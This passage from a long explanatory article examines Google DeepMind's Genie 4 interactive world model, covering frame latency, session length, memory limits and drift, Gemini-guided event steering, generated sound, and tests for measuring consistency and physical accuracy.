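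The 42 milliseconds are only part of the delay a player notices, because the signal also has to travel to the data centre and back. If that takes 150 milliseconds, the player sees three or four more frames before the character can respond, even if the model adds no delay.

Some video models make this worse by generating several frames at once, called a chunk. A chunk of 12 frames lasts half a second at Genie's frame rate. If the player presses a key just after the model has started on one chunk, the character may not react until the next. Chunks make it easier to keep movement smooth, but shorter ones let the character respond sooner. Google describes Genie 3 as working frame by frame and hasn't said whether Genie 4 uses chunks.

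A one-minute session takes 1,440 frames and a three-minute session takes 4,320, and the model has to produce every frame on time.

### Hardware for every player

A live world uses computing hardware for as long as it runs. In January, Fruchter told Bellan that each Project Genie session had its own dedicated chip, and that Google had limited sessions to 60 seconds so more people could use the app.

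Other AI services can share hardware among users more easily than Genie can. A chatbot can answer one user's question while another reads its last reply, and a video generator can queue requests. Genie has to keep producing 24 frames per second even when the player is standing still, because parts of the scene, such as candle flames in a corridor, still have to move.

Session length therefore directly affects how many people Google can serve. If each player needs one chip and sessions run back to back, a chip can serve 60 players an hour with a one-minute limit, 30 with a two-minute limit and 20 with a three-minute limit. Tripling the length of Genie 3 sessions would have required three times as many chips for the same number of sessions, unless Google had made the model more efficient.

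Google hasn't said what a session costs to run. Its developer price of about $6 per minute would be $363 an hour, but that price may include a large profit or be below cost. Hardware doesn't seem to be the only reason for the time limit. Developers pay for every second, so Google could earn more from longer sessions, yet it reportedly stops them after two minutes. It may not have enough chips for longer sessions, or the worlds may deteriorate if they run longer.

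Each frame can also take more computation as a session gets longer. Genie models use transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. An ordinary transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a video quadruples the number of comparisons. Bruce and colleagues had the first Genie compare the tokens within each frame, and then compare each token only with those in the same position in other frames, so most of the computation grew in proportion to the number of frames. Google hasn't said how Genie 4 limits the computation needed for a long history.

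### How far back the memory reaches

The simplest way to limit that computation is to discard old frames. The first Genie could use only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video at its training footage's 10 frames per second. Genie 3's one-minute memory covers 1,440 frames, 90 times as many.

A model can store intermediate results from these frames instead of complete pictures. Many video models keep these results in a key-value cache so that they don't have to process the whole history again for each new frame. The cache still takes up space on the chip and grows with every frame, so the model eventually has to drop or compress its oldest entries.

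Sixty seconds after the player locks the door, the model's one-minute memory no longer contains any frames of that action. If the player looks back after 50 seconds, new frames of the door would enter memory and stay for another minute. Those frames would help preserve the door's colour and brass lock, but not the fact that the player locked it.

Memory can also fail before it reaches its limit. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, distinguishes between implicit memory, which a model keeps in its internal state, and explicit memory, such as a stored three-dimensional map. Implicit memory may fade as a session gets longer. Genie 3's emergent consistency seems to rely on implicit memory, so its one-minute figure is better understood as a maximum than as a guarantee that every detail will last a minute.

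### How small errors grow

Even a model with unlimited memory would have trouble with long sessions, because its memory would include its own mistakes. If the model draws the brass lock slightly too red in one frame, it uses that frame as a guide for the next and may draw the lock redder still. After several hundred frames, the lock could look like copper. This gradual, unintended change is called drift.

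The usual way of training video models makes them vulnerable to drift. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) explains that many models learn to predict the next frame from real footage, in which the earlier frames are always correct. During use, they work from frames they generated themselves. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Because these models train on correct frames, they get no practice at recovering from their own errors.

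A simple calculation shows why even rare errors matter. Suppose an object has a probability of 0.9999 of surviving each new frame unchanged, and that each frame is independent of the others. The probability that it survives a whole session is 0.9999 multiplied by itself once for every frame:

P(survival) = 0.9999^(24 × seconds)

The table gives the result for this probability and for two others.

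| Probability of surviving each frame | After 1 minute | After 2 minutes | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement of Genie 4. At an error rate of one in 10,000 frames, the player would lose a quarter of all objects in two minutes. A room with ten objects would have only about a 6% chance of keeping all ten for that long. To give a single object a 99% chance of lasting two minutes, the model could make an error in only about one frame in 290,000.

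In a real session, the frames aren't independent. An object that stays on screen is probably safer than the calculation implies, because each frame gives the model another example to copy. An object that goes off screen is at greater risk, especially once it passes the memory limit. Drift can also make later errors more likely, since the model has to continue from pictures increasingly unlike its training data. The risk would therefore be low for the coat of a detective who is always in view, and much higher for a door she left behind a minute ago.

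### Research on reducing drift

Researchers outside Google have published several ways of making generated video last longer. Google hasn't said whether Genie 4 uses any of them.

One of the most influential is Self Forcing, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It addresses exposure bias by having the model generate video during training as it does in use, piece by piece, with its own earlier pieces as the history for each new one.

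It is hard to find a correct answer to train the model on. If its version of the detective is half a step to the left of her position in the real footage, no real frame shows what should come next. Self Forcing avoids this problem by using a second model, the teacher, which generates whole clips at once. Training makes the first model's videos more like the kind the teacher produces, without requiring each frame to match a particular original.

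The method reduces exposure bias but doesn't remove drift. *Rolling Forcing* reports that severe errors still build up when a video runs longer than those used in training. A model trained on short clips may therefore fail in a two-minute session. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) also notes that researchers have seen colour shifts and blurring even after removing the mismatch between training and use, so exposure bias can't be the only cause.

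Self Forcing doesn't always beat ordinary training, either. *PhysStream* (2026), a paper on video that follows physical motion, compares the two using the same starting model and the same amount of computing. Ordinary training with correct earlier frames came out best on five of eight measures. On photometric consistency, or how stable the picture's colours and brightness are, it scored 81.7 to Self Forcing's 75.4. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the Self Forcing model was given less information about the motion it was meant to produce and generated each piece in only four steps. *PhysStream* still considers that kind of model attractive for its speed, and a live world may also have to give up some quality to run fast enough.

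*Connected Self Forcing* (2026) tries to fix a weakness in the earlier Self Forcing method. According to the paper, Self Forcing treats the stored history as fixed during training, because tracing every error back through the whole video would take too much computing. If a late frame shows the wrong door, training can improve how the model uses its stored history, but not how it stored the door.

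*Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) addresses this by going through each video twice. The model first generates the video as it would in normal use. It then processes the stored history again in a way that lets errors in later frames improve how it records earlier ones. In tests on long videos, this method did better than Self Forcing, particularly at keeping the main subject, background and layout consistent. A player returning to the corridor would notice if these changed.

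*End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need a teacher. The researchers damaged the earlier frames during training to imitate the errors the model would make in use, and trained it to produce a good next frame anyway. The method matched the quality of teacher-based methods and was more consistent on longer videos. The researchers attribute the improvement to training on full-length videos, which teacher-based methods often can't do.

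### Research on longer memory

Training with imperfect frames doesn't help if the model has already discarded the frame it needs, so other researchers have given models a way to look up older material. Guo and colleagues' system includes a simple version of this, selecting only the most relevant earlier frames for each new part of the video. The amount of history used for a frame can stay the same as the session gets longer.

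WorldMem and a similar method, Context-as-Memory, choose frames by location. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes both as keeping a bank of past frames and searching it for those whose field of view overlaps with what the player is about to see. When the player turns back towards the door, the system can retrieve a frame of the door from several minutes ago and ignore thousands of frames of the garden.

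*ZYT-World* (2026), a real-time simulator for driverless cars, uses such a search. It considers only stored views from within 20 metres of the car's position and 45 degrees of its heading. From these it picks three at least 1.5 metres apart, so that they don't all show nearly the same thing, and adds the one closest in time. The model uses all four to generate the new picture. The system searches stored views only for two front-facing cameras and passes the information to the other five, which avoids seven separate searches.

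Retrieving an old frame can also limit drift, because a frame from the first few seconds contains fewer accumulated errors than a recent one. But the old frame can be out of date. If the player has since painted a brown door blue, the model has to follow the recent frames instead of the retrieved one, which is harder than finding a frame of the right place.

Other systems build a map as they go. *GSExplorer* (2026) keeps a three-dimensional scene alongside the generated video and uses it to guide the next frames. The main problem is that a video model doesn't always move the camera exactly as instructed. If the player asks to move forward one metre and the camera moves only 80 centimetres, a map that assumes a full metre will put objects in the wrong place. *GSExplorer* therefore estimates the camera's position from the generated video and filters out inconsistent parts before updating the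 scene.

A map like this could keep a corridor in the same shape for much longer than Genie's memory allows, but the system has to build and update the map while the player moves.

Words may be better suited than maps or frames to recording facts such as whether a door is locked, since "the door is locked" takes up far less space than a minute of video. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a system called GLP, in which a language model provides the long-term memory and reasoning while a diffusion model draws the scene. Genie 4's combination of a language model and a diffusion model sounds similar, and in principle its Gemini component could keep track of the lock after the relevant frames were gone, though Google hasn't said that it does.

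## Changing a world while exploring it

A Genie 4 user standing at the locked door can type "the door swings open", and the door opens in the running world, without a new preview image or a restart. *Genie 4: A new generation of world simulation* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), the October post that introduced the model, lists "steering powered by Gemini models" among the model's main features. A typed instruction may therefore pass through a Gemini model before it reaches Genie 4.

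### What a user can type

Google DeepMind's page on Genie 4 lists landscapes, events, camera moves, new characters and weather changes as things users can prompt, and its prompting advice also includes sound. Users still walk and look around with the keyboard and mouse, so prompts are most useful for changes those controls can't make. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Request | Example | What has to change | What should stay the same |
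|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | "It starts to snow" | Sky, light, surfaces and background sound | The street and the people in it |
| Camera | "Rise above the rooftops" | The viewpoint | Everything in the world |
| Person or object | "A postman comes round the corner" | One part of the picture | The rest of the street |
| Sound | "A church bell rings" | The sound | The picture, apart from any bell in view |
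| Event | "A storm drives everyone indoors" | Several things, in the right order | The buildings, and who went into which |

Genie has to redraw the whole street to make it snow. Adding a postman is a smaller change, but his appearance can be harder to keep consistent. He wasn't in a preview image, so the model generates his face and uniform when he first appears and then has to match them.

According to Google DeepMind, clear text often appears only when the opening description includes it. A user who types "a sign on the shop reads Closed" while exploring a world may get a sign with garbled text, so it is safer to include the sign's wording in the original prompt.

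Google DeepMind also warns that details shift more noticeably after several complex edits, which is a reason to save prompts for changes that matter.

### How one request becomes a storm

Suppose the user is in a market square with a dozen other people and types "a storm breaks and everyone runs indoors". The event might last 20 seconds, or 480 frames, which Genie 4 generates in order. If it had to follow the whole sentence from the first frame, people might start running before it rained, or the square might simply empty.

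In October, Google described a way of dealing with this. Gangwar reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash acts as a guiding agent for prompts with complex events. It splits the goal into smaller steps, watches the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and adjusts the steps if the user asks for something else. With the storm, the process might go like this:

1. Gemini interprets the request in light of the current scene. In a fishing village, a storm could send waves over the harbour wall, while in a desert town it could bring sand.
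2. Gemini 3.8 Flash divides the event into steps: clouds cover the sun, rain begins, the traders cover their stalls, people run for the nearest doors, and the doors close.
3. Genie 4 receives an instruction for the current step and generates new frames from it, along with the earlier frames and the user's key presses.
4. Gemini checks the new frames. If the sky is still blue, it can repeat or reword the instruction. Once the clouds have arrived, it can move on to the rain.
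5. The user types "one trader stays behind to save her cloth". Gemini revises the remaining steps so that everyone else runs indoors.

Google DeepMind says the aim is to create "plausible cause-and-effect sequences". The crowd is probably the hardest part of this sequence. The company lists complex interactions between several independent agents as an open research problem, so a dozen people looking for shelter might all choose the same door or walk through one another.

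How the instructions enter Genie 4 is unknown. *拉爆游戏引擎？*, an analysis on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, considers two possibilities. Genie 4 might keep everything about the people and objects in the same internal data as the picture. That suits complicated movement, but nothing directly forces the model to preserve a fact such as who went into which house. Or the system might keep a separate record of such facts and feed it to the model, but it would then have to keep the record up to date and translate it into pictures. With either method, Genie 4 can't redo earlier frames to suit a new instruction and has to continue from what the user has already seen.

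Google DeepMind says Genie 4 gets its realism from Gemini Omni, the video model it builds on, and its reasoning from other Gemini models. In the storm, the shine on wet cobbles and the way people hunch as they run would come from Omni, and the order of events from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind doesn't explain further how Genie 4 builds on Omni. Genie 4 could have started as a copy of Omni or learned from Omni's videos.

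### When an instruction arrives late

Genie 4 can't pause while Gemini works. If Gemini takes one second to examine the scene and write the next step, Genie 4 produces 24 more frames in that time, and the user may have walked somewhere else.

The delay doesn't matter much for a storm, which builds slowly. 雷峰网 describes a harder case, in which a motorcycle is approaching a junction when Gemini detects a red light. Gemini writes an instruction to slow down, but the motorcycle keeps moving until the instruction arrives. At 50 kilometres an hour, it travels about 14 metres in a second, which could put it in the middle of the junction.

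The site suggests borrowing a method from robot control, in which a fast system handles continuous movement and a slower one steps in only at important moments. Each instruction could carry the timestamp of the frames it was based on, so the system could discard outdated instructions. Some actions would also need a safe stopping point. A robot arm carrying a cup can change direction halfway, but it has to put the cup down before it picks up a plate. According to 雷峰网, DeepMind hasn't published how it schedules instructions.

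### What Gemini can't see in the frames

Gemini can tell from the picture whether the sky is dark, but not whether a door is locked.

雷峰网 finds the same difficulty in a DeepMind demonstration where a robot arm uses a pipette to drip liquid into a laboratory plate. The arm can come down, pause and rise again without any liquid reaching the plate. A careful guiding model would therefore need to flag steps that look finished but might not be, and look for more evidence before going on. DeepMind hasn't said whether Gemini 3.8 Flash does this.

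The instruction can also make the evidence unreliable. If Gemini prompts Genie 4 with text describing the arm filling the plate, Genie 4 may generate a full plate simply because the text described one. Gemini then detects the full plate and marks the step as a success. 雷峰网 compares this to a Chinese idiom about pointing at a deer and calling it a horse. The false success would mislead anyone using the simulation to test whether the arm could do the job. The same behavior does no harm in the market square, where the user asked for a storm and only wants to see one.

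雷峰网 proposes keeping a written log of events, such as a door closing, but points out that the log could conflict with the picture. If the log lists the door as closed and a new frame shows it open, the system has to work out whether someone opened it, the log is out of date, or the picture has drifted.

### Sound generated with the picture

Genie 4 adds background sounds that the user's prompt doesn't mention, such as birds in a forest, according to Gangwar. In its announcement, quoted by らぼまる, Google promises audio "from ambient soundscapes to character dialogue". Google DeepMind says characters can speak directly to the user. It mentions only keyboard, mouse and text as controls, so users would presumably reply by typing.

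Genie 4 can also generate music. One of Google DeepMind's sample prompts describes a man playing a saxophone on a platform in the middle of a lake, with no background music apart from instruments in the scene, which suggests that Genie 4 might otherwise add some.

Sound is harder to generate live than to add to a finished video. A sound editor can find the frame in which a door slams, put the bang there, and move it if it comes slightly early. Genie 4 has to produce the bang at the same time as the slam, and can't correct it once the user has heard it. Sound also needs finer timing than pictures. At 48,000 samples per second, a common standard for digital audio, each frame of a 24-frame-per-second video lasts for 2,000 samples.

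Speech commits the model further ahead, because a three-second sentence lasts for 72 frames. When the trader says her first word, Genie 4 hasn't yet drawn her mouth saying the last one, and the user might walk away or start a storm before she finishes. Her voice would then have to get quieter or break off naturally.

Thunder, by contrast, is the sound of something no longer on screen. If lightning strikes a kilometre away, the thunder should arrive about three seconds, or roughly 70 frames, after the flash. To time it correctly, the model has to retain information about the flash and its approximate distance.

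Genie 4's design may make some of this easier. According to 雷峰网, a system that generated sound and pictures at different rates would have to pass timing information from one part to the other. Genie 4 reportedly predicts both with a single model, so the slam and the bang can come from the same prediction. Google DeepMind lists the accuracy of real-time audio as an area for improvement, but doesn't say what goes wrong or how often.

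### How this differs from Genie 3

When presenting Genie 3 at the NeurIPS conference, Parker-Holder and Fruchter said its promptable world events let users "model counterfactuals", or try out what would happen if something were different. A researcher could run a street scene in sunshine and then again with a sudden storm. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* mentions a related use, testing how AI agents deal with the unexpected.

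*DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations* (2025) reported that the agents could only move around inside a world, because they lacked the reasoning needed to alter it themselves. In the October design for Genie 4, an AI model alters the world throughout a complex event.

Google has described the guiding loop only for Genie 4. If the "real-time events" that AlternativeTo lists among the Genie 3 upgrades are typed prompts, a Genie 3 user could still create a silent version of the storm, but would have to guide it by hand instead of leaving that to Gemini. The user would type "dark clouds cover the sun", wait for the clouds, then type the next step. Five prompts of five words each would take about 40 seconds at an ordinary typing speed, and it is hard to steer a character while typing.

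Genie 3 allows three minutes for exploring and changing a world. Google DeepMind says that Genie 4 supports "around a minute of continuous interaction", compared with two minutes in some other accounts. A 20-second storm takes up a third of a one-minute session.

### The Gemini companion and what subscribers get

Project Genie also has an optional Gemini companion that suggests where to go and can trigger events during a session. For example, it might suggest that a user in a market square try the alley behind the church, then start the church bells as the user walks there.

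The companion offers its own ideas, while Gemini 3.8 Flash works on what the user has asked for. Someone who wants to explore undisturbed can leave the companion off. When the companion triggers an event, it probably sends Genie 4 the same kind of written instruction a user would type, so the event could take up session time and contribute to drift just as a user's instruction would.

It is less clear how much of the October design reached subscribers in November. らぼまる's quotes from Google's announcement confirm mid-session prompts and native audio, including dialogue. They don't mention Gemini 3.8 Flash or the companion. The only assistant they mention is the Project Genie agent, which works outside sessions.

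Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page, updated since the release, still describes Gemini interpreting prompts and making plans "behind the scenes", so subscribers probably have some form of the guiding loop. But the page doesn't specify which Gemini model does this, or whether it works the same way in Project Genie as in the developer version. Running a second model for every player would add to the cost of a session, so Google might use it only for complicated requests.

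Subscribers can run a rough test by typing the whole storm as one request and then leaving the keyboard alone. If the clouds, the rain and the running appear in that order, some model has probably divided the request into steps, although Genie 4 might sometimes manage a short sequence without help.

### A robot playing checkers

DeepMind's most ambitious demonstration of the idea used a different Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon, which Google describes as a general-purpose model for reasoning about the physical world. Argon directed Genie 4's simulation of Apollo, a humanoid robot, carrying out a task in a game of checkers. Genie 4 generated both the robot and the board.

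Argon made a detailed plan and sent the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation was running. 雷峰网 explains that these captions alternate with the generated video, so Argon didn't have to decide the whole sequence in advance. For example, it could direct the robot to pick up a piece, then add a caption specifying where to put it.

Checkers is a demanding choice because a small mistake can ruin the game. On a standard board, pieces can occupy 32 squares. When one piece jumps over another, its starting square and the captured piece's square become empty, and its landing square becomes full. The other 29 must stay unchanged, even while the robot's arm hides some of them. The hand must also keep hold of the piece from one caption to the next.

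Two weeks earlier, Google had shown Argon doing something similar with Gemini Omni. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon directed a pair of simulated robot hands to spell "ARGON" with five scattered Scrabble tiles in 33 steps. After each stretch of video, Argon looked at selected frames and wrote the next instructions, with a time for each movement.

Rao's prompt to Argon shows what a video model needs help with. Rao told Argon to ask for one simple movement in one direction at a time, to keep the idle hand from blocking the view, and to state which parts of the table became empty after a tile moved. Without that last instruction, the video model presumably might have left a copy of the tile behind, which in checkers would put an extra piece on the board.

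In the Scrabble task, Argon could take time to analyze each piece of video before requesting the next. In the checkers simulation, Genie 4 kept generating while Argon worked. That makes the checkers result more impressive, if it worked reliably.

Whether it did is hard to judge. Google DeepMind says that the recordings on its page show real-time interactions, but also that it has shortened them. It doesn't give a success rate for the robot experiment or the number of attempts. It also doesn't compare the simulated movements with those of a real Apollo robot, so the demonstration provides little evidence about Genie 4's value for training robots.

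雷峰网 suggests using a simple program to check whether each move is legal. The program would have to read the board correctly from the picture. The site also proposes starting the same scene twice and changing one action. If a robot hand ends up holding a piece both when it reaches for it and when it misses by two centimetres, Genie 4 is generating the result from the caption rather than the movement.

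### Hybrid world models

In DeepMind's hybrid world model, the language model plans the sequence of events and the diffusion model generates what the user sees and hears. The two demonstrations suggest that these halves are fairly easy to separate. Gemini 3.8 Flash guided Genie 4 in one and Gemini 4 Argon guided it in the other, apparently by sending it text both times. If Genie 4 needs only text from the language model, Google could improve the planning by switching to a better Gemini model, without training a new Genie.

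Text instructions also leave out physical details. "Move the red piece forward and to the left" doesn't specify how tightly the robot should grip, how high it should lift its hand or exactly where the square is. Genie 4 has to infer these details from the picture, so even a perfect plan can end with a piece halfway between two squares. A better planner could help only by detecting the mistake and requesting a correction.

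Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page doesn't compare results with and without Gemini guiding the video model, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement over Genie 3 comes from Gemini's planning and how much from a better video model. A direct test of this hybrid approach would use the same worlds and requests in both conditions and count how often the events happened as requested.

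## Checking whether a world holds together

Genie 4 predicts every frame, so a world can look convincing and still contradict what the player saw half a minute earlier. A player who isn't watching for changes would probably notice a house disappearing but could easily miss a teacup changing colour.

### What can go wrong

Google DeepMind has given several warnings about Genie 4. In October, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (the newsletter Popular AI, 2026) reported that the company acknowledged drift and counted complex interactions and spatial accuracy among its open problems. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page, updated since the November release, also covers sound and text. The table lists these warnings beside the failures a player might see.

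| Failure | Example | Google's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Objects change or vanish | A blue cup is green when the player looks back | Objects and details can drift in longer sessions, while moving around or after complex edits |
| Places differ on return | A row of three houses now has four | Spatial accuracy is an open problem |
| Implausible physics | A cart rolls through a fence without breaking it | Complex interactions are an open problem |
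| Late response to the controls | The character keeps walking after the player lets go of the key | Characters could be slow to respond (January, about Genie 3) |
| Mistimed sound | A door closes and the bang comes afterwards | Real-time audio needs to become more accurate |
| Unreadable text | The letters on a shop sign turn into squiggles | Clear text often appears only if the opening description includes it |

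A surprising scene can still be consistent with earlier ones. If the player walks over a hill and finds a second castle, the castle contradicts nothing, because no earlier frame showed what was there. It is an error only if the player has already seen an empty field in that spot. Some changes are also plausible, such as a cat leaving a windowsill, but a stone fountain should stay where it was.

### How long Google expects a world to last

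Google has tended to give higher figures for consistency at launch than in later descriptions. DeepMind said in 2024 that Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute. The team later said in an interview with the newsletter speedrun, *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, that Genie 2's worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds.

Something similar happened with Genie 3, which DeepMind introduced as largely consistent for several minutes. WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation* reports, from a Google presentation at the 2026 Game Developers Conference, that Genie 3's worlds begin to lose consistency after about a minute because of memory constraints. Earlier prototypes had lasted only a few seconds.

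These figures don't necessarily conflict, since a world can begin to deteriorate after one minute and still be mostly recognisable after three. Google advises developers that objects are most likely to persist in the first 45 to 90 seconds, which is probably closer to what a subscriber will usually get than the two minutes reported for Genie 4 in October.

### What outsiders have seen

In Google's Genie 3 video of a character painting a wall, the paint is still there when she turns back. When The Verge tried the Genie 3 prototype in January, trails of paint vanished and a racetrack turned to grass. The app stopped sessions after 60 seconds, so the model evidently loses some things within the one minute that DeepMind says its visual memory covers.

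The most specific observations of Genie 4 come from people who watched Google's demonstration footage and discussed it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Popular AI lists three of their observations.

In a sequence with a dragon, a second castle appears as the camera moves. This would be an error only if the footage had already shown that part of the landscape without a castle.

One of the castle's towers also changes from square to round between about 0:29 and 0:40. Eleven seconds is 264 frames, far less than the model's reported span of consistency. But Google shortened the sequences in its demonstrations, so if there is a cut between those two points, more than eleven seconds passed in the generated world.

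In the third observation, a motorcyclist in Hong Kong starts the scene bareheaded and later has a helmet. Google's published prompt asks for a male rider without a helmet, so Genie 4 both changed the rider and departed from the prompt. This probably happened because most motorcyclists in the training videos wore helmets. As the rider's first appearance has less influence on new frames, the model may generate a more typical rider. This kind of drift is hard to notice because the result looks more normal than what the user asked for.

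The same problem can be hard to see in a crowd. Google's footage includes a Japanese railway platform full of moving passengers, and Popular AI points out that generating another plausible commuter isn't enough if the original one has effectively disappeared. A viewer wouldn't notice the change unless they were following that passenger.

Hands-on evidence is thinner. 凤凰网 describes a user's test in which a mouse in a suit stands on a Victorian tea table among cakes and hot coffee. The user typed instructions for a porcupine to walk past and for the mouse to grow wings and fly. The mouse took off and landed on a coffee cup, and the site was impressed that the scene held together. But it also describes a row of porcupines walking past behind the cup. If the user asked for only one, Genie 4 got the number wrong, though the clip otherwise looks successful.

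Tim Simmons of *Theoretically Media* also had early access and made a video exploring Genie 4's scale, consistency and interaction limits. Popular AI recommends the video for examining similar questions but doesn't report how often anything failed.

These observations of Genie 4 all date from October. They don't show how the model behaves for subscribers in Project Genie, where session limits, server load and the version of the guiding loop may differ.

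### Why demonstration clips can't give a failure rate

Viewers can't calculate a failure rate from a published clip, because they don't know how many sessions the company recorded or what happened in the ones it left out.

Choosing which recordings to show can hide how often a model fails. If a model fails in 40% of its sessions, someone who records five sessions has a 99% chance of getting at least one without a failure (1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99). That clip would be genuine, but viewers couldn't tell from it how often the model fails.

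Shortening a clip hides failures too. If half of all two-minute sessions contain a failure, and failures are equally likely at any moment, a random 20-second excerpt has only about an 11% chance of containing one. In practice, editors choose the excerpt, and one who wants a lively clip will probably cut the slow walk away from an object and back, which is the part that tests whether the object persists.

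Viewers' reports are biased the other way, toward errors, because people are more likely to post about a tower that changes shape than one that stays the same. The Hacker News observations show that some errors survived Google's selection and editing, which would be unlikely if errors were extremely rare. But these observations aren't enough to tell whether Genie 4 fails in one session in three or one in thirty.

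### A test subscribers can run

A subscriber can estimate a failure rate by moving away from an object, returning after a fixed time, and repeating this often enough to count the failures. The test below takes about 50 seconds per session, which should fit within the minute or so of interaction that Google DeepMind gives for Genie 4.

1. Describe a room containing a table with "a few small things on it", without saying what they are. Check that the preview image shows them clearly, and write down each object's colour, shape and position.
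2. Enter the world and look at the table for ten seconds.
3. Turn away, walk into another part of the room or building, and return so that the table has been out of view for 30 seconds.
4. Compare the table with the notes. Count the return as a failure if any object is missing, new, or different in colour, shape or position.
5. Start a new session and repeat the test until there are 20 returns.

The description leaves out the objects because Genie can use it throughout the session. If the description mentioned a red apple, the model could put one on the table even after losing every frame that showed the first. The player would count that as a success, although nothing had carried over from the earlier view. For the same reason, the player shouldn't type anything about the table during the session.

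Each return needs a new session because errors build up. If an apple turns into a pear on the first visit, the pear may well still be there on the next five, and the player would count one mistake six times.

It also helps to settle the rules for step 4 in advance. Otherwise, a player who likes Genie 4 might excuse a cup that has moved slightly, while a sceptic would count it as an error.

Suppose the table is wrong on 3 of the 20 returns. The observed failure rate is 15%, but another 20 returns could easily produce one failure or six. A standard way of expressing this uncertainty is the Wilson 95% interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of returns and *z* is 1.96:

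interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 20, this gives 0.206 ± 0.154, or about 5% to 36%. The table shows the same calculation for other results.

| Failures | Returns | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 3 | 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 6 | 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 15 | 100 | 15% | 9% to 23% |

A model that fails in one in seven sessions could still get a perfect score over 20 returns. Twenty returns are also too few for most comparisons between models. If Genie 3 failed six times and Genie 4 three times, Genie 4 would appear twice as reliable, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

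A hundred returns would narrow the range considerably. They would take about 83 minutes of exploration, plus the time to generate each world. Subscribers wouldn't pay extra unless they reached a usage limit. A developer would pay about $500 at Google's prices, or $100 for 20 returns.

### Finding out why an object changed

After a failed return, the player can test whether the object changed because it was out of view by running a second set of sessions in which the table stays on screen for the whole 50 seconds. If objects change just as often in these sessions, turning away isn't the problem, and the cause is more likely ordinary drift. If they change only after the player has turned away, the model is probably failing to recover information from earlier frames.

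Varying how long the player stays away can also help distinguish gradual drift from a memory limit. The player could return 20 times after 10 seconds away and 20 times after 40 seconds. Drift should make failures steadily more common as absences get longer, while a memory limit should cause a sudden jump once an absence exceeds the limit. The January app's 60-second sessions were too short to test Genie 3's stated one-minute memory, but the model's sessions have reportedly lasted up to three minutes since the November upgrade, so a player can now try absences both shorter and longer than a minute.

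Google warns about movement and complex edits as well as long sessions, and the player can test each separately. Turning on the spot for 30 seconds tests memory without much movement. Typing "it starts to rain" before returning tests whether a weather edit also changes the table. It is best to change only one of these at a time.

Popular AI suggests a more demanding test in which an AI agent picks up an object, puts it down and returns to it after several other actions. The model should then show the object where the agent last put it, even if earlier frames show it elsewhere. A model that relies too heavily on an old frame would show the object back where it started.

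### Testing physics, controls, sound and text

A scene can look physically plausible without being accurate. The newsletter Popular AI notes that a watermelon bursting believably in one clip doesn't establish that mass, force and momentum stay consistent across hundreds of variations. It recommends repeating the collision under different conditions.

A falling ball makes a simple version of this test. Without air resistance, the time an object takes to fall depends on the square root of the height:

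t = √(2h/g)

Here *h* is the height and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A heavy ball takes about 0.78 seconds to fall three metres, or 19 frames at Genie's frame rate. From 12 metres, four times the height, it takes twice as long, about 1.56 seconds or 38 frames.

Comparing two fall times is more useful than measuring one, because nobody can measure exactly how tall a generated building is. A player can drop a ball from a first-floor window, then from one four times as high, and count the frames in the downloaded videos. The second fall should take about twice as long. If both take the same time, the falls may look convincing, but the model has got the relationship between height and time wrong. This test also needs repeating, since the model might do better on the next attempt.

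To measure the delay in the controls, the player can film the keyboard and screen together with a phone in slow motion. At 240 frames per second, a delay of 150 milliseconds lasts 36 frames. Part of the delay may come from the network, so the measurement is worth repeating on a different internet connection.

The downloaded video is also the easiest way to check sound. The player can find the frame in which a door shuts and see whether the bang starts there. Each frame of delay is about 42 milliseconds.

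A player can test text with a single sign by giving its exact wording in the opening description, then reading it at the start, from close up and after looking away. If the letters are clear at first and garbled later, the model can produce the text but can't keep it stable. Drift doesn't explain letters that were never clear.

### What a proper benchmark measures

According to Popular AI, Google's launch examples for Genie 4 didn't include a reproducible physics benchmark that compared the model's predictions with measured movements. A standard test like this would let researchers compare models under the same conditions.

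Researchers have built suitable tests for other models. In *Toward Memory-Aided World Models* (2025), Lian and colleagues collected about 250 hours of video, or 20 million frames, from 150 locations in Minecraft. The player travels in loops and returns to earlier places, so researchers can compare what a model generates for the return with what the game showed. The team evaluated four existing world models.

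Minecraft suits this purpose because its engine records every block. In a Genie world, a tester can only compare later frames with earlier ones. This makes views from a new angle harder to judge, because several pictures might be consistent with everything the player has seen.

Physics-IQ, introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed et al., 2025), measures the physical accuracy of AI-generated video. The researchers filmed 66 physical scenarios twice each from three angles, producing 396 videos. They gave AI video generators the beginning of a scene and compared the generated continuation with the real one. Two takes of the same scenario never match perfectly, so the researchers defined 100% as the level of agreement between their own two takes.

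The best model scored less than 30%. OpenAI's Sora scored about 10%, even though its videos were the hardest to tell apart from real ones. Evidently, a model could make realistic-looking videos without getting the physics right, at least in early 2025.

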